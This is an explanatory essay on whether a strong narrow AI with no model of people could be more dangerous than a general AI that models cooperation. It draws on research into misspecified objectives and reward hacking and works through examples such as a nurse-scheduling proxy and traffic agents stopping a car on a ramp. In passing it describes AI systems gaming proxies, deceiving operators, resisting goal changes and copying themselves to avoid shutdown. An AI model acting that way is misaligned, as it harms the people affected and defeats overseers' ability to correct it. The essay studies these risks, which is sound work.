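# Whether a powerful narrow AI system could be more dangerous than a general AI that models human cooperation

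## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they do a task and in how many kinds of task they can do. A *narrow system*, such as a chess program, is competent in only one or a few domains, however strong it is there. A *general system* is competent in most domains in which people work, including dealing with people. Most warnings about severe harm from AI concern general systems, on the reasoning that a program able to do most of what people do could also defeat them. But some writers argue that a system with great ability in one domain, and no grasp of what people value or how they cooperate, could do more harm than a general system that has that grasp.

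The argument starts from the gap between what people want and what they tell a machine to do. The *true objective* is what the people responsible for a system want from it, including what they did not think to say. Builders usually give the system a *proxy* instead, a measurable quantity to optimise. Suppose a hospital wants to treat its patients well and sets a scheduling program to minimise the average waiting time. This is a *misspecified objective*, one that leaves out or distorts part of the true objective, because it ignores who needs care most. The program could score well by putting every quick, trivial case ahead of the slow, serious ones. That would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the true objective. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-scale risks from AI, traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960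 about the difficulty of matching "the purpose put into the machine" to what people actually prefer.

A *human model* is what a system has learned that lets it predict what people want, believe, approve of or will do. Its *model of cooperation* is the part that covers how people coordinate, keep agreements, and trust and punish one another. *Reach* is the range and size of the effects a system can have, directly or through people and machines that act on its output. *Correction* means that people notice a system doing harm and stop or change it in time.

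### The argument in five premises

No single founding text sets the argument out. Several writers have stated parts of it, and together the parts make five premises:

1. A system can be powerful in one domain without having a human model.
2. The objective that people give it will leave out things they value.
3. Strong optimisation damages what the objective leaves out.
4. A system with a model of cooperation would detect that it was about to damage something people care about, and would hold back or ask.
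5. The narrow system's reach is large enough for the damage to be serious.

The mechanism in the third premise comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Krakovna (2015) summarises it in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, an optimiser is likely to push variables that matter to people to extreme values if its objective omits them. Her example is a self-driving car instructed to reach the airport as fast as possible, with no value placed on speed limits or pedestrians. Under that objective, any second the car gains by not slowing down for someone counts as an improvement.

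Without the fourth premise, the argument shows only that a narrow system can do serious harm, which few people would contest. The comparison with general systems depends on the idea that a model of cooperation changes behaviour. Even with that idea, the five premises support only a conclusion about harm from incomplete objectives. A general system might avoid this kind of accident and still do more harm in other ways, because it can do more things or because people find it harder to stop. Concluding that a narrow system is more dangerous overall therefore requires another premise about everything else a general system can do.

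### Who has argued something like it

Hernandez-Orallo (2017), a researcher on the measurement of intelligence, argued in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* that the real danger lies in the "infraintelligence" of autonomous systems, and proposed that people ask whether to fear "supersilly robots". He reviewed worries he had heard at a conference on beneficial AI that January, including systems that take a goal literally, treat everything (people included) as a resource, or meet a situation nobody prepared them for. He observed that an autonomous system needs intelligence to foresee consequences, understand what the law allows or cope with surprises, and that "learning others' values needs intelligence too".

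Hernandez-Orallo's opinion piece has no experiment behind it and covers only part of the argument. The robots he describes have too little intelligence, but he does not require them to be brilliant at anything, so a household robot that is mediocre at every task fits his description as well as a system with superhuman skill in chemistry does. His list also includes dangers that more intelligence could make worse, such as a system that prevents its designers from changing its goals or one that manipulates people's perceptions. He acknowledged that people should be wary of truly intelligent systems with autonomy in the longer term, and he thought the main issue was how unequally intelligence is distributed.

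Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, came closer on narrowness in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a viewpoint for Communications of the ACM. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI systems, unlike any animal, have very high expertise in a small area and none elsewhere. He expected more systems that are "super-intelligent in a narrow area and incredibly dumb everywhere else". He thought the danger was that people would watch a machine beat everyone at Go, assume it must be clever in other ways too, and then use it where it does not work. For example, a diagnostic system might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it knows nothing about. Pedro Domingos had made a similar complaint in the University of Washington's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of artificial intelligence* (2015), where he said the trouble with computers is that "they're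 too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

Bundy's diagnostic system fails because it is working outside its area of competence, whereas the five premises describe a system that is fully competent at its task and does damage by succeeding at it. Bundy's remedy was to give systems an internal model of their own limits so that they could warn users who exceed them. That would help the hospital with the unfamiliar disease, but it would do nothing about the scheduling program, which never leaves its area of competence.

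In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They noted that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, and that strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning "may be a dangerous combination", but did not develop the point. They also judged that the risks from narrow systems of every strength likely stem more from human actions.

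A more recent article, *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". That prediction could summarize the first and fifth premises. Most of the article's examples, though, involve people who want to do harm: an expert who develops a novel bioweapon with a strong biological model, attackers who run cyber operations at scale, and amateurs who get help with a dirty bomb. One example without a malicious user is the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, which may have contributed to several suicides. But this example supports the other side, because GPT-4o is a broad system and its flattery depended on having learned what people like to hear.

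### The opposite expectation

Krakovna accepted the premises about omission and optimisation but drew the opposite conclusion. She wrote that narrow AI already has unintended consequences, citing an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection) was supposed to build an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from neighbouring computers and used it as the required oscillation. She argued that the same kind of surprise from a general system, "more opaque and more powerful than a narrow AI, would likely be far worse". She also expected such a system to be able to break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, after which people might be unable to shut it down. The World Economic Forum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (2018)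 stated flatly that narrow AI "remains under human control" because it can operate only in one or a few domains.

Neither statement answers the claim as well as it seems to. Krakovna compares a narrow system with a general one that is also more powerful, and the difference in power alone might explain the worse outcome. The World Economic Forum's version infers that a system can be controlled because it is narrow, but Krakovna's essay contains a counterexample. She remarked that shutting down copies is already a serious problem with computer viruses, which do one thing and have no model of humans.

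### Four properties that vary separately

The two sides often misunderstand each other because "narrow" and "general" each combine several properties. These are a system's strength (how well it performs a task), its breadth (how many tasks it can perform), whether it has a model of humans, and its motive (what its behaviour is actually directed at).

Morris and colleagues separated strength from breadth. One axis of their chart rates performance, from "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman". The other axis has two columns, narrow and general. Stockfish, a chess program, is at the top of the narrow column, while the chatbots of 2023 are near the bottom of the general one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) keeps the distinction and does not count a system that is superhuman in a single domain as a superintelligence.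 But as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property, and their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed graded levels instead. Their objection is fair, and "narrow" and "general" are best read as two ends of a range.

Crossing breadth with the human model gives four combinations.

| | No human model | Human model |
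|---|---|---|
| Narrow | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Cicero, which negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy |
| General | Hypothetical: a system expert in all of science and engineering that has learned nothing about people | Assistants built on large language models, the nearest existing case |

The general system without a human model is hypothetical. Nobody has built one, and a system that knew nothing about people would not count as general, because dealing with people is part of what makes a system general. Morris and colleagues made much the same choice when they wanted any test for AGI to include theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

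The claim compares a narrow system that has no model of humans with a general system that has one, so the systems differ in both breadth and human modeling. If the general system turns out safer, either difference may be the reason. A cleaner test would hold breadth, strength and reach fixed and change only the system's model of humans. Cicero is relevant because it is a narrow system that has such a model.

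Motive is the property easiest to overlook. Morris and colleagues rightly called the ability to model users accurately "a necessary component of alignment", but a system could have that ability and still harm people. Krakovna argued that people understand the "goals" of evolution without adopting them, as when they eat sugar for the reward signal, and that a system with a perfect understanding of human values would not necessarily adopt those values either. The fourth premise therefore contains two claims, that the system can predict what people would object to and that this prediction restrains it. Evidence for the first claim, which is about knowledge, is not evidence for the second, which is about motive.

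### Accident and misuse

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the usual division of AI risk into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and accidents, in which systems cause harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. The claim is about accidents. When a terrorist uses a biological model to design a pathogen, the objective omits nothing the terrorist cares about, so the premises on omission and holding back do not apply. The Transformer article therefore gives the claim little support, although it discusses the dangers of narrow systems. Misuse might also bear on the claim, because a system with a human model might recognise a malicious request and refuse it, whereas a system that handles only molecules cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner. But that is an argument about access and safeguards, which people can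 supply from outside the system.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division left out a good deal, and their example involves a narrow system. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such causes structural. Blaming the crash on a machine without regard for pedestrians would leave out the engineers' decision and the pressures behind it.

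Other taxonomies divide the risks slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and acknowledges that a risk may fall under several of them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It argues that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can reduce the risk drastically, so severe harm is significantly less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. This counts against the claim, because a narrow system with no model of humans cannot scheme against its overseers, and its accidents therefore seem to count as mistakes.

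That judgement rests on reasoning about engineering practice, and its weakness is that testers mostly find the harms they think to measure. Builders who forgot a value when they wrote the objective may well forget it again when they write the tests. A test can still reveal a harm that nobody had listed, if someone looks at the results and the damage shows up early.

Published surveys do not settle which kind of system is more dangerous. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks compiled from earlier classifications, lists harm from systems that must reason about moral issues but can't, and harm from systems with dangerous capabilities such as manipulation, without ranking them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that narrow AI in fields like medicine, advertising and banking "can pose significant risks", but its subject is general-purpose AI. If such documents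 record more harm from general systems, that may be partly because people have studied those systems more.

### A rough way to keep accounts

A simple product helps to locate the disagreement. It comes from no published source, it is introduced here only as an aid, and nobody has measured the quantities in it:

expected harm ≈ *o* × *a* × *R* × *f*

Here *o* is the chance that the objective omits something important. Given an omission, *a* is the chance that the system acts on it instead of checking with someone. *R* is reach, expressed as the amount of harm done if nobody intervenes, and *f* is the chance that correction fails. Writing N for the narrow system and G for the general one, the narrow system is the more dangerous of the two exactly when

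(*o*<sub>N</sub> × *a*<sub>N</sub>) / (*o*<sub>G</sub> × *a*<sub>G</sub>) > (*R*<sub>G</sub> × *f*<sub>G</sub>) / (*R*<sub>N</sub> × *f*<sub>N</sub>)

The comparison depends on how much more often the narrow system commits the error and how much worse the error is when the general system commits it. Suppose, for illustration, that both objectives are equally incomplete, the narrow system always acts on the gap, and the general system does so one time in twenty. The narrow system is then worse only if the general system's reach multiplied by its chance of escaping correction is less than twenty times the same product for the narrow system. If general systems have far greater reach, the claim requires them to avoid the error very reliably, since a modest improvement in behaviour would not be enough.

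Advocates of the claim concentrate on *o* and *a* because a human model affects those two. A system with no information about people cannot detect a gap in its objective, so it will not check unless its builders have told it when to, and *a* stays close to 1. A system with a human model may fill the gap from what it knows, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis expects of a system with common sense. If its builders also let it learn its objective from people, *o* may fall too. This reasoning does not show that a narrow system has greater reach or is harder to correct. The fifth premise requires only that its reach be large enough, and advocates can draw support for that from the psychologist Gary Marcus. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written just before the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2023 appeared, Marcus argued that the critical factor is power, often in the form of access, more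 than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He was criticizing unreliable chatbots, which are broad, but his point about access holds for any system that people put in control.

Critics focus on *R* and *f*. Krakovna's program copies itself, which gives it wide reach and also defeats correction. Morris and colleagues placed the gravest concerns at the highest levels of general ability, where a system that outperforms its operators across many tasks might deceive them to achieve a misspecified goal. That scenario accepts the advocates' premise that the objective is incomplete, but differs on what a model of humans leads the system to do. Bundy's position also depends on *R* and *f*. He held that the ordinary errors of dumb machines threaten individuals and not humanity, but that such a machine could threaten humanity if, for instance,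 people let it launch weapons of mass destruction on its own. He recalled that a moonrise and a flock of geese had each set off missile early-warning systems, and that a person in the loop had stopped any retaliation. The American missile-defence proposal of 1983 would have had to act within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene, so its design would have raised *f* nearly to 1.

Multiplying the four quantities assumes that they can vary independently, but they can't when the system models people. The same ability to predict how people will react can lower *a*, if the system uses it to avoid doing what they would object to, or raise *f*, if the system uses it to keep them from noticing. Which of these happens depends on the system's motive, which the formula doesn't include.

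## Whether a system can be powerful and know little about people

The first premise says that a system can be very strong in one domain without a human model. Board games provide the clearest examples. In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing except the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described how it learned. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v* that estimates the result. To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has rarely tried. It plays both sides of every game. The finished game gets a score *z* of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and training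 adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where π records how often the search visited each move. The first term is large when the forecast of the result was wrong, the second when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. Nothing in the formula refers to a person.

AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish. It also found, on its own, each of the 12 openings that people play most often. Behaving like people is weak evidence that a system has a model of them. In this case, a simpler explanation is that people and the program were both searching for good moves.

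The second version of AlphaFold, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. The network receives a protein's sequence of amino acids, together with related sequences, and outputs a position in space for each heavy atom. Training reduces the distance between those positions and the measured ones. In a blind test on unpublished structures, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Human wishes don't affect how a protein folds, so representing them would not have improved the predictions.

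Both kinds of system have become stronger since. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo rating scale. By the standard Elo formula, a 44-point gain means scoring about 56 percent against the older version. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates version 19 to 5 September 2026. The team trained it on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from another chess engine, Leela, rather than by people.

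In biology, Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE. The company says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a test of how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. Scientific American called the system a major advance but reported that outside scientists could only guess how to match it. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* lists public scientific datasets as the source of the model's training data. IsoDDE's task suggests that it also lacks a model of people.

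### Savants and the single scale

AI systems that do many things can also have uneven abilities. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the word "savant" for AI systems that far exceed people in some respects and fall well short of them in others. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) applied it to chatbots, which she counts as general intelligences because they combine material across many subjects, unlike the "calculator-like" programs that excel at chess and Go. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, generally scored well above the average person on standardised exams, yet chatbots of that period invented facts, echoed their users' opinions and sometimes behaved erratically.

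Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, built on her category to argue against placing AI systems on a single line from narrow, through human-level, to superintelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no neutral way to list them or to decide how much each should count. If a system's abilities are *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, its overall score is *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ, with positive weights. When one system is better at chess and another is better at driving, some weights put the first ahead and others put the second ahead. A system scores at least as high as another under every choice of weights only if it is at least as good at everything.

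The argument is sound, but its importance depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If every new model improved at almost everything at once, a single score would lose little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede this when they say that a single scale discards a great deal "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". They offer little evidence about current systems. Writing in February 2026, they named everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as continuing weak points but gave no figures. These examples are evidence that AI abilities are uneven, but not of how uneven they are or whether the gaps are closing.

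Breadth alone reveals little about how well a system models people, which matters for the claim that a powerful narrow system could be more dangerous than a general one. A general system could be excellent at chemistry and programming but poor at foreseeing what people will object to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against judging a system by one test, since a bizarre mistake does not prove that it is weak overall and a high IQ score does not justify trusting it on other tasks. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that talks fluently about fairness may still miss a consideration that a particular task leaves unstated.

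### Whether contact with people forces a human model

The main objection to the first premise is that dangerous systems without a model of people should be rare. A system whose domain includes markets, politics or war has to predict people to succeed, so it will acquire a model of them. If the domain excludes people, the system has no such model, but its direct effects on people are limited.

The first half of the dilemma fails for one large class of conflicts. Consider a game with two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average gain when the first uses strategy *x* and the second uses *y*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, if players may randomise,

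max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) = min<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*)

A first player who uses the strategy that achieves the left-hand side gets at least that value on average against any opponent. In a balanced game the value is zero, so the player does not lose on average. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that well-designed self-play converges on such a strategy, in principle for any finite game of this kind. The program does not have to know anything about the person it plays against.

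Games of bluff are a demanding test because they seem to require psychology. In Stratego, a war game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego by playing itself. One of its networks learned to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces from these self-play games, in which the true arrangement is recorded. When choosing a move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements and tests its options against each. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer could study how it played between games, but the program could not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

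The network that guesses hidden pieces models an opponent, but it learned only from games the program played against itself. Its guesses work on people to the extent that people also arrange their pieces to win. The network has no information about what Niemeijer would not want to happen to him outside the game.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in a faster war game, in which players move armies through fog and can feint on one side while attacking on the other. The program learned only from wins and losses, in seven days on four graphics processors. It receives a running record of the enemy's total army and territory, so it can infer whether the enemy is expanding or massing troops. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

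Cooperation is different because a program that practises with copies of itself may not learn the conventions people use. Two motorists do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, so the program may settle on the left and be useless in a country that drives on the right. More practice won't help, because both conventions are perfect solutions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* similarly notes that agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

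Experiments with Diplomacy, the negotiation game that Cicero plays, exposed the problem. In the "no-press" version, players exchange no messages but still have to support one another's moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports on DORA, an agent trained without human data. DORA was superhuman in the two-player game. In the full seven-player game, one DORA agent did no better than average against six agents built from human data, while one agent built from human data lost badly against six DORA agents. DORA had found a stable way to play that differed radically from how humans play.

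*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that agents which started with a policy learned from people, and then improved through self-play, did not end up modelling people well. A system can therefore lose much of its model of people as it gets stronger. Later work on Diplomacy kept the agent close to human play during training, which produced a strong agent that also performed well with people. Ataraxos has since set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but those records do not show how well it would play with human partners. Earlier self-play agents had done poorly with them.

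Politics looks much more like seven-player Diplomacy than Stratego, and so does most real war, which involves allies, civilians and terms of surrender. The objection is right that success in such domains requires knowledge of how people cooperate. But people could put that knowledge into the simulator that self-play requires, rather than into the system itself. Sokota and colleagues hope for practical results only on problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. A simulator of an election has to contain voters, and the system would learn only about what the simulator's builders put into them.

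Predicting people also doesn't always require knowing what they value. A program that forecasts electricity use can learn that demand rises at six on winter evenings without any information about cooking, cold or illness. A trading program can predict prices from earlier prices. These programs do have a human model, since the term covers anything that predicts what people will do, but it is thin. It covers the behaviour of crowds and leaves out what anyone would object to, which is the part the argument's fourth premise depends on. Thin models probably become less accurate when circumstances change and old patterns no longer hold. A system that represents why people act should then predict better than one that has only their past totals. The pressure towards a richer model therefore grows as the situations a system must handle become less familiar, and it may never become strong in a stable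 environment.

### Systems with no people in their domain

The other half of the dilemma is about systems like AlphaZero, whose moves affect nothing beyond the game. AlphaZero is harmless mainly because nobody has connected it to anything important, not because it has no model of people. A program that runs a city's water pumps to minimize electricity use might have an excellent model of pipes, tanks and pressure but no representation of the people who drink the water. If it saves power by letting the pressure drop in a hilltop district, a hospital there still loses its supply. The missile early-warning systems in Bundy's examples also had no model of people, yet they were part of the systems for waging nuclear war.

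This half of the objection therefore depends mostly on the word "direct", since reach covers indirect effects too. Isomorphic Labs says that its drug designers use IsoDDE every day, so a system that handles only molecules already influences which medicines people develop. A person stands between that system and any patient, but with the pumps there may be nobody in between, or only someone who checks the electricity bill and nothing else.

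*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay that urges more research on advanced AI without human models, points out that such systems are hard to put to good use, because someone else has to turn a vague human need into a fully specified task. The essay asks how anyone would get from a machine that proves theorems, or one that manufactures with atomic precision, to a better future. This difficulty is real for ambitious goals and might slow the spread of such systems, but it offers little protection in the case of the pumps. A water company can specify enough of the task to make the program profitable, and install it, without specifying everything the city cares about.

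### Traces of people in neutral tasks

Systems can model humans to varying degrees, and strictly speaking few have no human model at all. *Thoughts on Human Models* observes that even tasks that seem independent of humans carry some information about the people behind them. Its main example is a program that designs a mass transit system. The designers may want it to consider only tracks and timetables, but a good network depends on how people use it, so some knowledge of them is hard to keep out. Even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever composed them, especially if they stand in for problems that people care about.

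AlphaFold's training data also carry such traces. According to the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the Protein Data Bank had structures for just over 55,000 distinct proteins, about one in 4,000 of the almost 220 million protein sequences then known. Working out a structure by experiment can take months or years, so researchers presumably chose proteins they had some reason to study. Their choices affect where the predictions are reliable. Isomorphic Labs notes that AlphaFold 3 can perform poorly on structures unlike those it was trained on. But this pattern in the data would give the network a model of people only if the network learned something from it that helps to predict them, and knowing which proteins laboratories tend to measure would help very little in predicting what the scientists, or their patients, want.

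Systems can thus be ranked roughly by how much they learn about people. AlphaZero is near the bottom, since the rules of chess reveal almost nothing about people. AlphaFold is slightly higher, followed by the transit planner and the electricity forecaster, whose data record what crowds do. Cicero learned from human games and messages, and large language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Thoughts on Human Models* predicts a similar range among future systems, with training in computer-generated worlds much less likely to produce a model of humans than training on human text and video.

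The amount of information about people in a task is only a rough guide, however, because that information reflects what the task's designers already had in mind. The transit planner can use data on passenger journeys to learn when commuters travel, but those data contain nothing about people who would have taken the train if there had been a station near them. Those may be exactly the people the planner's objective leaves out.

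## Why an incomplete objective leads to harm

Even careful designers of the transit planner could leave some passengers out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare writing an objective with writing a contract. Contracts rarely provide for everything because the parties make mistakes, some terms would be hard to enforce, and thinking everything through takes time and money. With a machine's objective, somebody also has to measure whatever goes into it. A video site can measure its advertising revenue easily, the quality of people's engagement only at some cost, and the well-being of its community hardly at all. Its objective will therefore probably include revenue and omit well-being.

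Leaving something out of an objective does no harm until somebody optimises the rest. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, trace it to his 1975 paper on British monetary policy. One of their examples is universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. But the law is only a rule of thumb, and it does not specify when optimisation starts to do harm or how bad the harm can get.

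### When two goods share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer both questions for a simple model. They describe the world with *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*<sub>*L*</sub>. People's true objective is a utility function *U*(*s*) that rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

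In a made-up example, the hospital scheduling program has ten nurses to assign. If *s*₁ nurses work on quick cases and *s*₂ on serious ones, *s*₁ + *s*₂ can be at most 10. The true value to the hospital is √*s*₁ + 2√*s*₂, but the program's proxy is only √*s*₁.

| Nurses on quick cases | Nurses on serious cases | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
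| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At the start, six nurses are idle. The program assigns them to quick cases, which raises both the proxy and the true value, so a manager would be right to be pleased with the early results. Once nobody is idle, the program can raise the proxy only by moving nurses from serious cases to quick ones. This adds 0.33 to the proxy but lowers the true value by about 2.5, leaving the hospital worse off than before it installed the program. The best arrangement has two nurses on quick cases and eight on serious ones. Its true value is 7.07, but its proxy score is 1.41, the same as at the start.

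Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this decline is general. If the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This result is an exact version of Russell's warning that an optimiser pushes omitted variables to extreme values.

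Reaching the floor leaves the hospital worse off than it began only if what the objective omits is important enough. If serious cases had a weight *w* in the true value instead of 2, *w* would have to be more than about 1.24. Below that, the gain on quick cases would outweigh the loss on serious ones.

The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives conditions under which the loss has no limit, so that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name. One condition is that the possible states with at least a given utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the compactness. Define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

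(∂*U*/∂*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (∂*C*/∂*s*<sub>*i*</sub>)

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, then (with some technical conditions on *U* and *C*) the set is compact. The tenth nurse on quick cases adds much less than the second did, while the loss of the last nurse on serious cases is very costly. The theorem holds for any method of optimisation, because it concerns where the process leads and not how the system gets there.

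Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation site whose utility depends equally on advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. Whichever two attributes its designers include in the proxy, total utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting level.

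Most real attributes have a minimum value, which weakens the theorem's conclusion that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. A city's water supply, for example, cannot fall below zero. The outcome can then be only as bad as the minimum allows, which may be tolerable for a video site but not for a water supply.

The error in the objective can also be much smaller than a missing attribute. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that is correct everywhere except at one intermediate step on the way to a goal, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the system must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can get the goal's reward again. It therefore gets a higher average score by staying at the intermediate step forever than by reaching the goal.

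### Whether an incomplete objective can be safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on competition for resources. Skalse and colleagues asked a more general question: can a proxy leave something out and still never mislead? A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

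*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

If *J*₁ is the proxy and *J*₂ the true objective, switching from π to π′ improves the score and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. But a proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is safe even though it omits the kitchen, because switching to a set of rooms that scores higher under this proxy never leaves the owner worse off.

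The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. On average, it scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on true value. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse plan higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem applies whenever the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the system can adjust its behaviour slightly in any direction. On such a set, it rules out a proxy that is useful, simpler than the true objective and guaranteed never to mislead. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and when two such sums have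 different weights, some trade usually raises one and lowers the other. For example, if the proxy counts *x* and the true objective counts *x* + *y*, adding one unit of *x* and removing two of *y* raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not help, because those also contain an open set.

If an AI chooses from a finite list of policies, the harmful trade may not be on the list. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful, safe proxy always exists when the list is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs another condition, which excludes only a degenerate case.

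A proxy that is hackable in this sense may never cause trouble. The definition treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a dishwashing robot's score counts as hackable if some behaviour would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably makes their definition too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy gives a worse true result than some base policy, such as typical human driving. If the hospital's base policy is its original arrangement, sending all ten nurses to quick cases is reward hacking, but assigning the six idle nurses to them is not.

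### What happened in experiments

Theorems about which policies exist cannot show whether a system will find the bad ones. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this with nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained neural networks on each proxy and then measured the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

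For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the true objective was short commutes and the proxy was the cars' average speed. Small networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic no longer had to make room, but the people on the ramp never completed their commutes.

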